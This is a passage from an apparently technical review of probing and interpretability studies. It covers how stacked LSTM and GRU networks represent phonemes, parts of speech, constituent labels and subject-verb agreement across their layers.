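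Information about the form of an utterance levelled off or declined partway up the stack. A probe predicted the length of an utterance best from layer 2. Another probe predicted whether a word occurred in an utterance, given the utterance and the sound of the word. It was most accurate on layer 4, at 79% against a chance level of 50%.

Higher layers mostly represented meaning more clearly. Similarities between the network's sentence representations matched human ratings increasingly well up to layer 4, then less well in layer 5. Chrupała and colleagues suspected that layer 5 had become too specialised in MS-COCO captions. On captions from that collection, agreement with the written-word network rose through all five layers.

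They also tested 34 pairs of words that sound alike, such as "sale" and "sail". Telling such words apart requires using context as well as recognising sounds. Probes generally did better on higher layers, though results varied widely between pairs.

Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, looked for phonemes in the same five-layer network. A probe identified them most accurately from layers 1 and 2. A second test, which didn't use a probe, took triples of syllables such as "be", "me" and "my" and checked whether the network's state for "my" was closer to its state for "me", which shares a consonant with "my", than to its state for "be". Chance accuracy on this test is 0.5.

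| Representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sound features given to the network | 0.72 |
| Convolutional layer | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| After the attention layer | 0.67 |

In this network, phonemes were clearest in layer 2 and the presence of words in layer 4, the order that the stacking claim predicts. This order also agrees with the shift from form to meaning in the phoneme network.

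A synonym test, however, indicates that much of the information about form is lost outside the recurrent stack. Alishahi and colleagues took captions containing one of two synonyms, made a copy of each with the other synonym, and trained a classifier to tell which word the network had received. This would be hard if the network represented only meaning. The classifier made few errors on any of the five recurrent layers but many more after the attention layer. The top recurrent layer therefore still distinguished words with the same meaning, and information about their sound was lost mainly in the attention layer.

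Later work by the same group complicates the earlier findings on phonemes. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) studied a newer image-matching network with four GRU layers, trained on human speech. By most of their measures, phonemes were best encoded in layers 3 and 4. They also compared trained and untrained networks, which the 2017 studies had not done. For single moments in the audio, a probe did almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one.

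In untrained recurrent stacks, phonemes became easier to decode in higher layers. Even with random weights, each layer mixes the features below it with some preceding context, which gives a linear probe more usable information. A rise in a probe's score from one layer to the next may therefore not be due to learning at all. The decline that Alishahi and colleagues found above layer 2 is harder to explain this way, because random mixing raises the score.

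Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, inserted a component after the first, second or third GRU layer of a similar network to convert activations into a limited set of codes. Which position gave the codes that best matched phonemes depended on the measure used.

### Stacking or the objective?

In a network that maps sounds to image features, the bottom layer receives the sounds and the top layer is used to predict the image features. Representations therefore probably shift from form to meaning between them, even if no layer corresponds to a level of linguistic structure. Alishahi and colleagues wrote that they expected this general pattern given the training objective. They found it more surprising that so much information about sound survived to the top layer.

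The training objective can change what a recurrent layer represents, even in a single-layer network. Kádár and colleagues trained two single-layer GRUs on the same captions with shared word vectors, one to predict the image and the other to predict the next word. They left out one word at a time and measured how much each network's final state changed. The image network responded strongly to nouns, less to adjectives, and little to most grammatical words. The next-word network responded more evenly and was relatively more sensitive to prepositions and determiners. Its units were also more closely associated with grammatical relations than the image network's were.

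Training with images can also change the final layers of a deep network. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) compares HuBERT, a transformer trained only on speech, with a version trained to match speech to images. The image-trained version has far less phonetic information in its final layers. Another version of HuBERT that also learns from visual input shows no such drop, so the effect depends on what the network is trained to do with the visual input.

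Phonetic information can also decline near the top of a network that isn't trained on meaning. In *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Belinkov and Glass (2017) studied a network with seven recurrent layers that learns to transcribe speech into letters. Among the recurrent layers, a probe identified speech sounds best from the fifth, with 33.7% accuracy over 60 categories, and did worse on the last two. In a smaller network with five LSTM layers, the third was best. Belinkov and Glass suggested that the top layers mainly represent relations between letters, which the network needs for spelling. Top layers generally seem to specialise in whatever the output requires, which is closer to meaning when the output is an image.

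Even training on images does not always make a network group words by meaning. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025) compared a speech transformer before and after image training, scoring how well words formed groups such as vegetables or musical instruments (the maximum score is 1). For groups of concrete words, the best layer scored 0.50 before image training and 0.21 afterwards. The trained network was better at recognising the same word in different recordings, which may be enough to find the right image without placing the word near others of similar meaning. In a text model, by contrast, image training improved the grouping by meaning.

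Gelderloos and Chrupała could have separated the effect of stacking from that of the training objective more directly by training the same three-layer stack to predict the next phoneme and repeating their measurements. If similarity in meaning still rose towards the top layer, the image objective could not be the sole cause. Neither this study nor the two from 2017 intervened on the phoneme features in the lower layers, so none of them shows that the upper layers compute word meanings from those features.

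A probe that identifies words might be relying only on their phonemes. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) tests this in two speech transformers by removing the information that a linear model can predict from phoneme labels. Probes still identified words with over 90% accuracy in the best layers, so those networks represent words as more than short phoneme sequences. The result does not show how they compute these representations.

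The image-matching experiments test for word meaning and overall sentence similarity, but not for constituents such as noun phrases. A network could match the two captions about benches in parks from their nouns alone.

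## Predicting parse-tree labels from each layer of four LSTM networks

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, tested for constituents directly by training probes to predict, from each layer of four stacked LSTMs, what kinds of phrase a word belongs to. Each LSTM had learned a different task. If higher layers assemble phrases and clauses, labels from higher in the parse tree should be easiest to predict from those layers.

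### Four labels for each word

A parse tree divides a sentence into constituents, which can contain smaller constituents. Brackets can show the tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table":

```
[S [NP [NP The keys] [PP to [NP the cabinet]]]
   [VP are [PP on [NP the table]]]]
```

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase. For each word, the probes predicted its part of speech and the labels of its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent constituents in the tree.

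| Word | Part of speech | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | plural noun | NP | NP | S |
| cabinet | singular noun | NP | PP | NP |
| table | singular noun | NP | PP | VP |

"Cabinet" and "table" differ only in the great-grandparent label, because "cabinet" is inside the subject and "table" is inside the verb phrase. Higher labels generally depend on more of the sentence, while the word alone is often enough to predict its lower labels. Always choosing a word's most frequent label is right 88.0% of the time for part of speech and 81.9% for the parent, but only 54.2% for the grandparent and 45.1% for the great-grandparent.

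### The networks and the probe

Blevins and colleagues examined four levels of recurrent layers in each network:

- The parser learned to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. It has four bidirectional layers, which read the sentence in both directions and join the two hidden states at each word. Its input includes the correct parts of speech.
- The semantic-role network learned to mark who did what to whom. Its eight layers alternate between reading forwards and backwards, so Blevins and colleagues joined them in pairs.
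- The translation network learned to translate English into German. They examined the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, which has four bidirectional layers.
- The language model consists of two separate four-layer LSTMs, one predicting the next word and the other the previous word. They joined the two networks' states at each layer.

The parser learned from parse trees, and semantic roles usually belong to whole phrases, so parsing and semantic role labeling both reward a network for finding phrases. Only the translation network and the language model learned without grammatical labels.

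For word *i* and layer *l*, the probe computes

$$y_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x_i^l))$$

where $x_i^l$ is the layer's hidden state at that word. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe has 300 hidden units, so it can combine features in ways that a linear probe cannot. Blevins and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, on sentences that the networks had not seen in training.

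### Accuracy by layer

*Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* reports these accuracies, in per cent. Layer 0 is the word's vector before any recurrent layer, and bold marks the best layer.

| Network | Label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Part of speech | **99.9** | 99.6 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 89.6 |
| | Parent | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.5 | **93.8** | 93.5 |
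| | Grandparent | 57.2 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 80.9 | **82.5** |
| | Great-grandparent | 46.5 | 59.1 | 66.6 | 68.3 | **71.8** |
| Semantic roles | Part of speech | 87.3 | **90.6** | 86.9 | 78.3 | 53.9 |
| | Parent | 79.8 | 87.3 | **88.9** | 88.4 | 78.7 |
| | Grandparent | 50.4 | 68.1 | 73.9 | **75.5** | 63.3 |
| | Great-grandparent | 44.1 | 54.2 | 61.6 | **64.5** | 54.9 |
| Translation | Part of speech | 86.2 | **92.7** | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
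| | Parent | 80.2 | 89.8 | 90.4 | **90.9** | 90.8 |
| | Grandparent | 53.7 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.7 | **77.8** |
| | Great-grandparent | 43.6 | 56.3 | 59.1 | 63.0 | **67.5** |
| Language model | Part of speech | 86.1 | 90.9 | **93.6** | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| | Parent | 81.3 | 87.2 | **92.3** | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| | Grandparent | 52.4 | 62.5 | **78.6** | 76.1 | 71.9 |
| | Great-grandparent | 42.5 | 47.0 | **64.2** | 63.0 | 59.7 |

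The semantic-role network fits the stacking claim best. Layer 1 best predicts part of speech, layer 2 the parent label, and layer 3 the two higher labels. All four labels become harder to predict in layer 4, where part-of-speech accuracy drops to 53.9%, far below the 88.0% achieved by guessing from the word alone. Blevins and colleagues suggest that information about the task replaces syntax in that layer.

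In the parser and the translation encoder, too, higher layers are best at predicting labels higher in the parse tree. The parser's layer 0 is best for part of speech, but this is trivial because the parser's input includes the correct tags. In the translation encoder, layer 3 beats layer 4 on the parent label by only 0.05 points, so the exact position of that peak means little.

In the language model, by contrast, all four labels peak at layer 2. The paper's abstract reports that network depth matches syntactic depth "in every case", but the poster by Blevins and colleagues more accurately says that higher labels peak on deeper layers "for most models". The exception matters because the language model is the only one of the four trained purely to predict words, and the claim is usually about that kind of training.

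The language model still shows a weaker form of the pattern. Layer 2 improves on layer 1 by more for higher labels, as shown in the first row of this table, which is calculated from the accuracies above.

| | Part of speech | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from layer 1 to layer 2, in points | 2.7 | 5.1 | 16.1 | 17.2 |
| Share of layer 1's errors removed | 29% | 40% | 43% | 32% |
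| Layer 2's share of the total gain over layer 0 | 35% | 46% | 61% | 79% |

This trend is partly due to how much room for improvement each label leaves. Layer 1 already predicts 90.9% of parts of speech, so layer 2 could add at most 9.1 points, compared with 53 for the great-grandparent. As a share of the remaining errors, the gain no longer rises steadily. The last row is better evidence for the claim. The first layer provides most of the improvement in part of speech, but on the great-grandparent it is less than two points better than guessing by word, and most of the improvement comes from the second layer.

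This suggests a division of labour between two layers, but not a progression through all four. Each network is also a single trained model. The four networks differ in size and training data, and Blevins and colleagues caution against comparing their absolute scores.

### Which words depend on each other

Blevins and colleagues also tested a different description of syntax, in which every word except one depends on another word in the sentence. In "the keys", "the" depends on "keys". A probe received the states of two words, *c* and *p*, along with their element-by-element product, and predicted whether *c* depends on *p*. Half of the test pairs were real dependencies, and the other half paired a word with a random word from the same sentence, so chance accuracy is 50%.

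| Network | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 68 | 77 | 81 | 88 | **95** |
| Semantic roles | 58 | 69 | 76 | **79** | 74 |
| Translation | 61 | **73** | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Language model | 62 | 74 | 78 | **80** | 73 |

The parser was trained on nearly this task, so its rise to 95% accuracy is no surprise. The translation encoder's accuracy peaks at layer 1 and then falls ten points, even though its accuracy on the great-grandparent label rises through layer 4. So which of its layers seems most syntactic depends on how one measures syntax. In the language model, accuracy on dependencies peaks at layer 3, one layer above the peak for every constituent label.

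The test may also be easier than it sounds, because a word often depends on one of its neighbours, while a randomly chosen word is usually further away. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting that two states come from nearby positions.

### Does each layer build on the one below?

Blevins and colleagues suggest that higher labels may peak in later layers because each layer uses the simpler syntax in the layer below to build a more abstract representation. This is the stacking claim, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they read out each layer separately and never changed a lower layer to see what happened above it.

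An upper layer could instead build a constituent label in its own recurrent state from information about individual words. The language model and the semantic-role network have highway connections, which let part of a layer's input bypass the layer. Information about words can therefore reach upper layers without first becoming information about phrases.

The probe could also build some of the structure itself. In the language model, the forward and backward networks never exchange information, so if a label depends on words on both sides, the probe has to combine the evidence.

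A third possibility is that higher layers contain less information about the current word and more about the surrounding words. Part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, so accuracy in predicting it would peak at a lower layer than accuracy for the great-grandparent label, which depends more on context. This could produce the semantic-role network's progression from layer 1 to layer 3 even if no layer built phrases from the parts of speech in the layer below.

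### Translation encoders and ELMo

Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) found similar but smaller differences between layers in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained four-layer LSTMs to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish. Their probes predicted parts of speech and semantic tags. Semantic tags make finer distinctions of meaning, such as between "herself" in "Sarah bought herself a book" and "herself" in "Sarah herself bought a book".

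Averaged over the five target languages, part-of-speech accuracy was 92.0% at layer 1 and 91.9% at layer 4, while semantic accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.2%. Part-of-speech accuracy was highest at layer 1 for three target languages and at layer 4 for French and Spanish. Guessing the part of speech from the word alone was 91.95% accurate, so these encoders contributed almost nothing to that task.

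Among individual semantic tags, layer 4 improved most on those that depend on a wide context, such as whether "and" joins two words or two clauses. Layer 1 was better for modal words such as "must" and "should". Belinkov and colleagues suggest that a probe can memorise these few words, which is easier in lower layers. This supports the idea that the best layer for predicting a label depends partly on how closely the label is tied to the word itself.

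They also trained the same architecture to reproduce its English input. Accuracy on both kinds of tag then fell with every layer above the first, so stacking alone does not make meaning clearer in the higher layers.

ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) is the stacked recurrent network that researchers have probed most thoroughly. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained it on about 30 million sentences so that other programs could use its hidden states as word representations. It has two LSTM layers in each direction, on top of a component that computes a vector for each word from its letters. A program that uses ELMo learns how much weight to give each layer:

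$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ is the state of layer *j* at word *k*, the weights $s_j$ add up to 1, and $\gamma$ scales the result.

A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy from layer 1 and 96.8% from layer 2. Layer 2 was better for identifying word senses, such as "play" as a theatre piece or as a move in sport, scoring 69.0 against layer 1's 67.4. Peters and colleagues matched each word to the sense whose known examples had the most similar average state. They trained no classifier for this, so a powerful probe cannot explain the difference. The layers of CoVe, an LSTM translation encoder, differed in the same way. But a word's sense is not a larger unit than its part of speech. Like Elman's hierarchy of word classes, this result concerns kinds of words, not how words combine into phrases.

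The same group examined phrases in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), using a four-layer version of the network. To represent a phrase, they joined the states of its first and last words, $h_a$ and $h_b$, with their product and their difference:

$$[h_a;\ h_b;\ h_a \odot h_b;\ h_a - h_b]$$

A linear probe then predicted the constituent type of every possible span, and a further step chose spans that formed a valid tree. Trees built from the best layer reached an F1 score near 80 out of 100, compared with 18.1 for word vectors that ignore context. Parts of speech were clearest in the bottom layer, constituents at or above that layer, and links between pronouns and the nouns they refer to near the top.

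The stacking claim predicts this order. However, the first recurrent layer already gave similar states to words in the same constituent, such as the words of "the new international space station", so phrases were partly visible there. The peaks also fall at different layers in networks with the same objective and number of layers. Parts of speech peaked at layer 1 here but at layer 2 in the language model that Blevins and colleagues studied.

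### Untrained networks that probe well

None of these layer comparisons shows how much of the information comes from training. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained two-layer LSTMs with LSTMs that still had their random starting weights. They tested parts of speech and supertags, which specify how a word combines with its neighbours. A transitive verb's supertag, for instance, specifies that the verb needs a noun phrase before it and another after it. There are 1,327 supertags, and a sequence of them almost determines the parse tree.

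They trained the probes on all the labelled sentences or a random 1% of them. The trained networks in this table are a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences and a translation encoder with attention trained on 5 million. The figures are percentages.

| Network and probe data | Part of speech, layer 1 | Part of speech, layer 2 | Supertag, layer 1 | Supertag, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
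| Untrained, all data | 93.7 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| Translation, all data | 95.9 | 96.0 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Language model, all data | 96.7 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Untrained, 1% of data | 74.5 | 68.7 | 60.9 | 54.4 |
| Translation, 1% of data | 92.9 | 92.1 | 81.2 | 77.3 |
| Language model, 1% of data | 94.8 | 94.3 | 83.9 | 82.9 |

With all the training data for the probe, the untrained network came within about three points of the language model's accuracy on parts of speech and eight on supertags. Zhang and Bowman thought the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. With 1% of the data, it had far fewer combinations to memorise, and the untrained network did worse than guessing from the word alone. The trained networks lost much less accuracy, so training had made the syntax easier to extract.

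The amount of probe data also changes which layer looks better. Layer 2 of the translation encoder leads on supertags by 0.6 points with all the data but trails by 3.9 points with 1% of it. Small differences between layers, such as the 0.05-point lead of the translation encoder's best layer in the experiment by Blevins and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence.

To test their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to name a word several positions away. The probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. In both kinds of network, layer 1 was better for immediate neighbours and layer 2 for more distant words, and the difference was especially clear in the untrained networks. The upper layers of an untrained four-layer network also held relatively more information about distant words.

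This widening of context could produce later peaks for higher labels, but it is not the whole explanation. In the untrained network, layer 1 predicted both parts of speech and supertags better than layer 2 did, so random stacking did not make syntax clearer in layer 2. Blevins and colleagues did not test how well an untrained network predicts their constituent labels. Doing so would show how much of layer 2's 17.2-point gain on the great-grandparent label comes from training.

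### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. In their control task for parts of speech, they gave each word the same random tag wherever it occurred. "Cat" might always be tagged as a verb and "the" as an adverb. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

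They compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained bidirectional LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors. For linear part-of-speech probes, the results were:

| | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2, which barely beats the untrained network, but layer 2 has clearly higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 can rely more on recognising the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. If so, layer 1's higher accuracy would not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

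The problem is more serious with more powerful probes. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 92.8% on random tags from layer 1, and its selectivity was only 4.5. Blevins and colleagues used 300 hidden units, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds have far more capacity than they need, and that ten were enough for parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict which word each word depends on. They report that layer 2 was more selective for every probe, but in their figures layer 1 was more selective with the simpler of the two probes (6.7 versus 6.2). Layer 1's accuracy with that probe was also 5.2 points higher. Word recognition therefore explains layer 1's advantage less well on this task.

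Selectivity can also rise without any improvement in how a layer represents syntax. From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 points on the random tags. Layer 2 is more selective only because words are harder to identify from it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. A layer that preserves which word is present already contains the information the task needs, so the score depends on the layer as well as the probe.

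### Measures that change the comparison again

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the layer's states. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so labels it must memorise take more bits than labels it can predict with a simple rule. On ELMo's layer 1, a probe scored 97.5% on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 85 kilobits to send and the random ones took 470. The method therefore separates syntax from memorisation more sharply than accuracy does. It also puts layer 1 ahead of layer 2 again, because the real tags took 103 kilobits from layer 2.

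Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues later introduced another method in *Conditional probing* (2021). It gives one probe both the word's context-free vector and the state of the layer under study, gives a second probe only the word vector, and subtracts the second probe's score from the first's. A layer's score therefore doesn't drop if the layer discards information about the word itself. Scores are in bits, and a higher score means that the layer adds more information about the label.

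| Label | Layer 1, ordinary comparison | Layer 2, ordinary comparison | Layer 1, word given | Layer 2, word given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Type of dependency | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Layer 1 is still ahead on both labels, but by less. Evidently some of its advantage, but not all, came from preserving the word. Hewitt and colleagues did not test constituent labels. Applying their method to the labels that Blevins and colleagues used could show whether part of speech still peaks at a lower layer than the great-grandparent label when every layer's probe is given the word.

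Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each score between a floor, what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, what the full input could predict. A rough version for the language model of Blevins and colleagues uses guessing by word as the floor and 100% as the ceiling. For the great-grandparent label, layer 1 is then 3% of the way from floor to ceiling and layer 2 is 35%. For part of speech, the figures are 24% and 47%. Rescaling makes layer 2's contribution to the great-grandparent label easier to see, but it cannot change which layer scores best, because every layer has the same floor and ceiling.

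A stricter baseline would include nearby words. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) uses one for ELMo, in which the probe sees only the context-free vectors of a word and its one or two neighbours on each side. Blevins and colleagues tried a looser version, adding the average vector of a word's context to the word's own vector, and it did worse than guessing by word. But an average discards word order, which distinguishes a noun after "to" from a noun before it. If a few neighbouring words in order predicted the great-grandparent label as well as layer 2 does, the network could achieve layer 2's high score without representing phrases.

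## Units that track subject number and sentence structure in a two-layer LSTM

A probe can read a phrase label from a layer even if the network never uses the label. Tests of subject-verb agreement avoid this problem by checking whether the network gives a higher probability to "is" or "are" as the next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

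### Agreement across intervening nouns

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, made agreement a standard test for recurrent networks. They took about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia, cut each sentence off just before a present-tense verb, and trained an LSTM with 50 units to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. The LSTM was wrong in 0.83% of cases, but most cases are easy, and a network given only the common nouns was wrong in just 4.2%. With four attractors before the verb, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6% and that of noun-only networks to 84%.

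That LSTM learned from labels for grammatical number. When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, it made eight times as many errors as the one trained on labels, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger published model, with two layers of 8,192 units, still chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone is not enough to teach a network subject-verb agreement.

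Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached the opposite conclusion with a smaller but more carefully tuned network. It had two layers of 650 LSTM units and was trained only to predict words. On the sentences from the 2016 study, it performed almost as well as the network trained on labels.

Gulordava and colleagues also checked whether such networks rely on meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose the right verb form just by knowing that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. They therefore replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, producing sentences such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". At least three words separated the two words that had to agree. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

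| | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English, always the more frequent form | 65.9 | 42.5 |
| English, LSTM that sees only five words | 70.2 | 58.2 |
| English, full LSTM | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Italian, full LSTM | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| Italian speakers | 94.5 | 88.4 |

The full LSTM scored about seven points lower on nonsense sentences than on the originals in both languages, and Italian speakers scored about six points lower. Meaning evidently helps both the LSTM and the speakers, but neither depends on it. The English scores are less certain than the Italian ones because they come from only 41 original sentences, each with nine nonsense versions.

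### Two units out of 1,300

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined the English network from this experiment. They generated sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the network still preferred the right verb. Units 988 and 776 had a far greater effect than the rest.

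| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | little change | 78.3% |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the network needs unit 988 to keep track of a singular subject across a plural noun, and unit 776 to keep track of a plural subject across a singular one. On the Wikipedia sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. The researchers found unit 988, the singular unit, only because they used controlled sentences.

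The damage is unlikely to come from zero being an unfamiliar value for these units. Each unit mainly stores one grammatical number, either singular or plural, and is probably close to zero when the subject has the other.

This table shows idealised values for the gates and memory cell of the plural unit, 776, as the network reads "the boys near the car" and has to predict "greet". A dash marks a value that does not matter at that word.

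| | boys | near | the | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate (share of old content kept) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input gate (share of new content added) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposed new content | −1 | – | – | – |
| Memory cell | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Output gate | – | – | – | 1 |

At "boys", the forget gate clears the cell and the input gate lets in −1, the unit's code for a plural subject. During the next three words, the forget gate stays open and the input gate stays shut, so the singular noun "car" never enters the cell. The network must predict the verb right after reading "car", so the output gate opens then, and the unit outputs tanh(−1), or about −0.76. The weights from this unit to plural verbs are negative, so the product is positive and raises the score of "greet" relative to "greets".

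If the sentence starts with "the boy" instead, the input gate of unit 776 stays closed at the subject, and unit 988 goes through the same steps. Unit 988 also encodes its number as a negative value, and its negative weights connect to singular verbs.

The gates that Lakretz and colleagues measured follow this scheme, except that the input gate is mostly but not completely shut at the word right after the subject. The researchers suggest that this helps with compound nouns such as "car keys", in which the second noun determines the number. There is also little risk of storing an attractor by mistake at that point in a sentence.

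### Units that follow the last noun

Removing either number unit did not hurt agreement in simple sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy", so the network must store number elsewhere too. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues excluded the two number units and trained a linear probe on the remaining activity at the subject. They then applied the same probe at later words, in sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject.

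For several words, the probe could still identify the subject's number. At the second noun, its score fell to zero (chance is 0.5). The probe was now wrong every time because the activity represented the second noun's number instead. The other units had stored the number of whichever noun came last.

Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. As with the two long-range units, their weights to singular and plural verbs have opposite signs. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the simple sentences more than removing ten random units did.

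The network has two ways of handling agreement. The short-range units implement the rule "agree with the most recent noun", which works for most sentences, and the two long-range units handle many of the cases where that rule fails. When the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units nearly always still encoded the correct grammatical number, so the error may come from the short-range units outweighing them. Lakretz and colleagues noticed this when they inspected the activations but did not test it further.

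### Unit 1150 and the control of the gates

Lakretz and colleagues expected some other units to represent the structure of the sentence, because something has to open and shut the number units' gates at the right words. They searched for these units using the depth of the parse tree, which is the number of constituents still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth tends to increase through a sentence, so they chose 4,033 words for which depth and position were unrelated.

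A linear regression on the activity of all units predicted depth in new sentences with an R² of 0.85, accounting for 85% of the variation. This score describes the whole network and doesn't require any single unit to represent depth. Lakretz and colleagues also reported no score for an untrained network, and Zhang and Bowman showed that such networks can do well on syntactic probes. The regression was more useful for finding individual units of interest. A few had exceptionally large weights, and the researchers called these syntax units.

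Removing the syntax units together hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five reported tests and just missed significance in the fifth (p = 0.052).

Lakretz and colleagues could interpret only one of these units, number 1150. Its activity rises between the main subject and its verb and drops sharply right after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb separates the two, as in "the boy that watches the dog greets the guy". The unit indicates whether the main subject's verb is yet to come, which is a simpler property than depth.

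This resembles the on-off state with which Hermans and Schrauwen's character network tracked parentheses, but it is harder to compute. A closing parenthesis is always the same character, whereas unit 1150 has to stay on at the verb "watches" and switch off at the main verb, "greets".

The weights from unit 1150 to the number units' forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming recurrent connections, and the weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. These weights suggest that while unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates open and the input gates shut, so the number units keep what they have stored. After the verb, its activity turns negative and both effects reverse, which lets the number units clear their cells and store the next subject's number.

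The two number units also inhibit each other. The weights between them are positive, but their activity is negative, so whichever unit is active tends to close the other's gates. This makes the network less likely to store singular and plural at once.

The evidence for this control is weaker than that for the number units themselves. Lakretz and colleagues inferred it from the weights and did not change unit 1150 to see whether the gates responded. When they removed each of the 1,300 units in turn, removing unit 1150 did not cause a loss comparable to that from removing a number unit. Other connections must therefore be able to control the gates at least partly without it.

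### What comes from the first layer

The two number units, the ten short-range units and the syntax units are all in the second layer. Unit 1150 acts on the number units through recurrent connections, so its state after one word affects their gates at the next, as in the single-layer version of the small example with units D, S and P. This circuit responds to sentence structure, but its known part works through time, not by passing features from layer to layer.

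The second layer receives the words only through the first, so the first layer must supply whatever makes unit 776 store a plural at "boys". It may also supply the signal that switches unit 1150 on and off. The circuit would support the stacking claim if that signal were a feature such as "a noun phrase has just ended" or "this verb belongs to a relative clause". If the signal were only the identity or part of speech of the current word, the second layer would be building the structure itself. Lakretz and colleagues analysed the recurrent connections to the number units' gates but not the connections from the first layer, so both possibilities remain open.

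In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) compared the two layers of the same network. They used probes to predict, at each word, whether the main verb was singular or plural. For sentences in which the network preferred the right verb, the probes averaged 74% accuracy from the first layer's hidden state and 90% from the second's.

This gap may largely reflect how long each layer retains number. The average covers every word of the sentence, so a layer that represents number clearly at the subject but soon loses it will score poorly. That explanation fits Chien and colleagues' finding that context lasts longer in the second layer of a network of this size. In an Italian network of the same design, the word vectors that enter the first layer already differ between singular and plural nouns, so number is available from the start.

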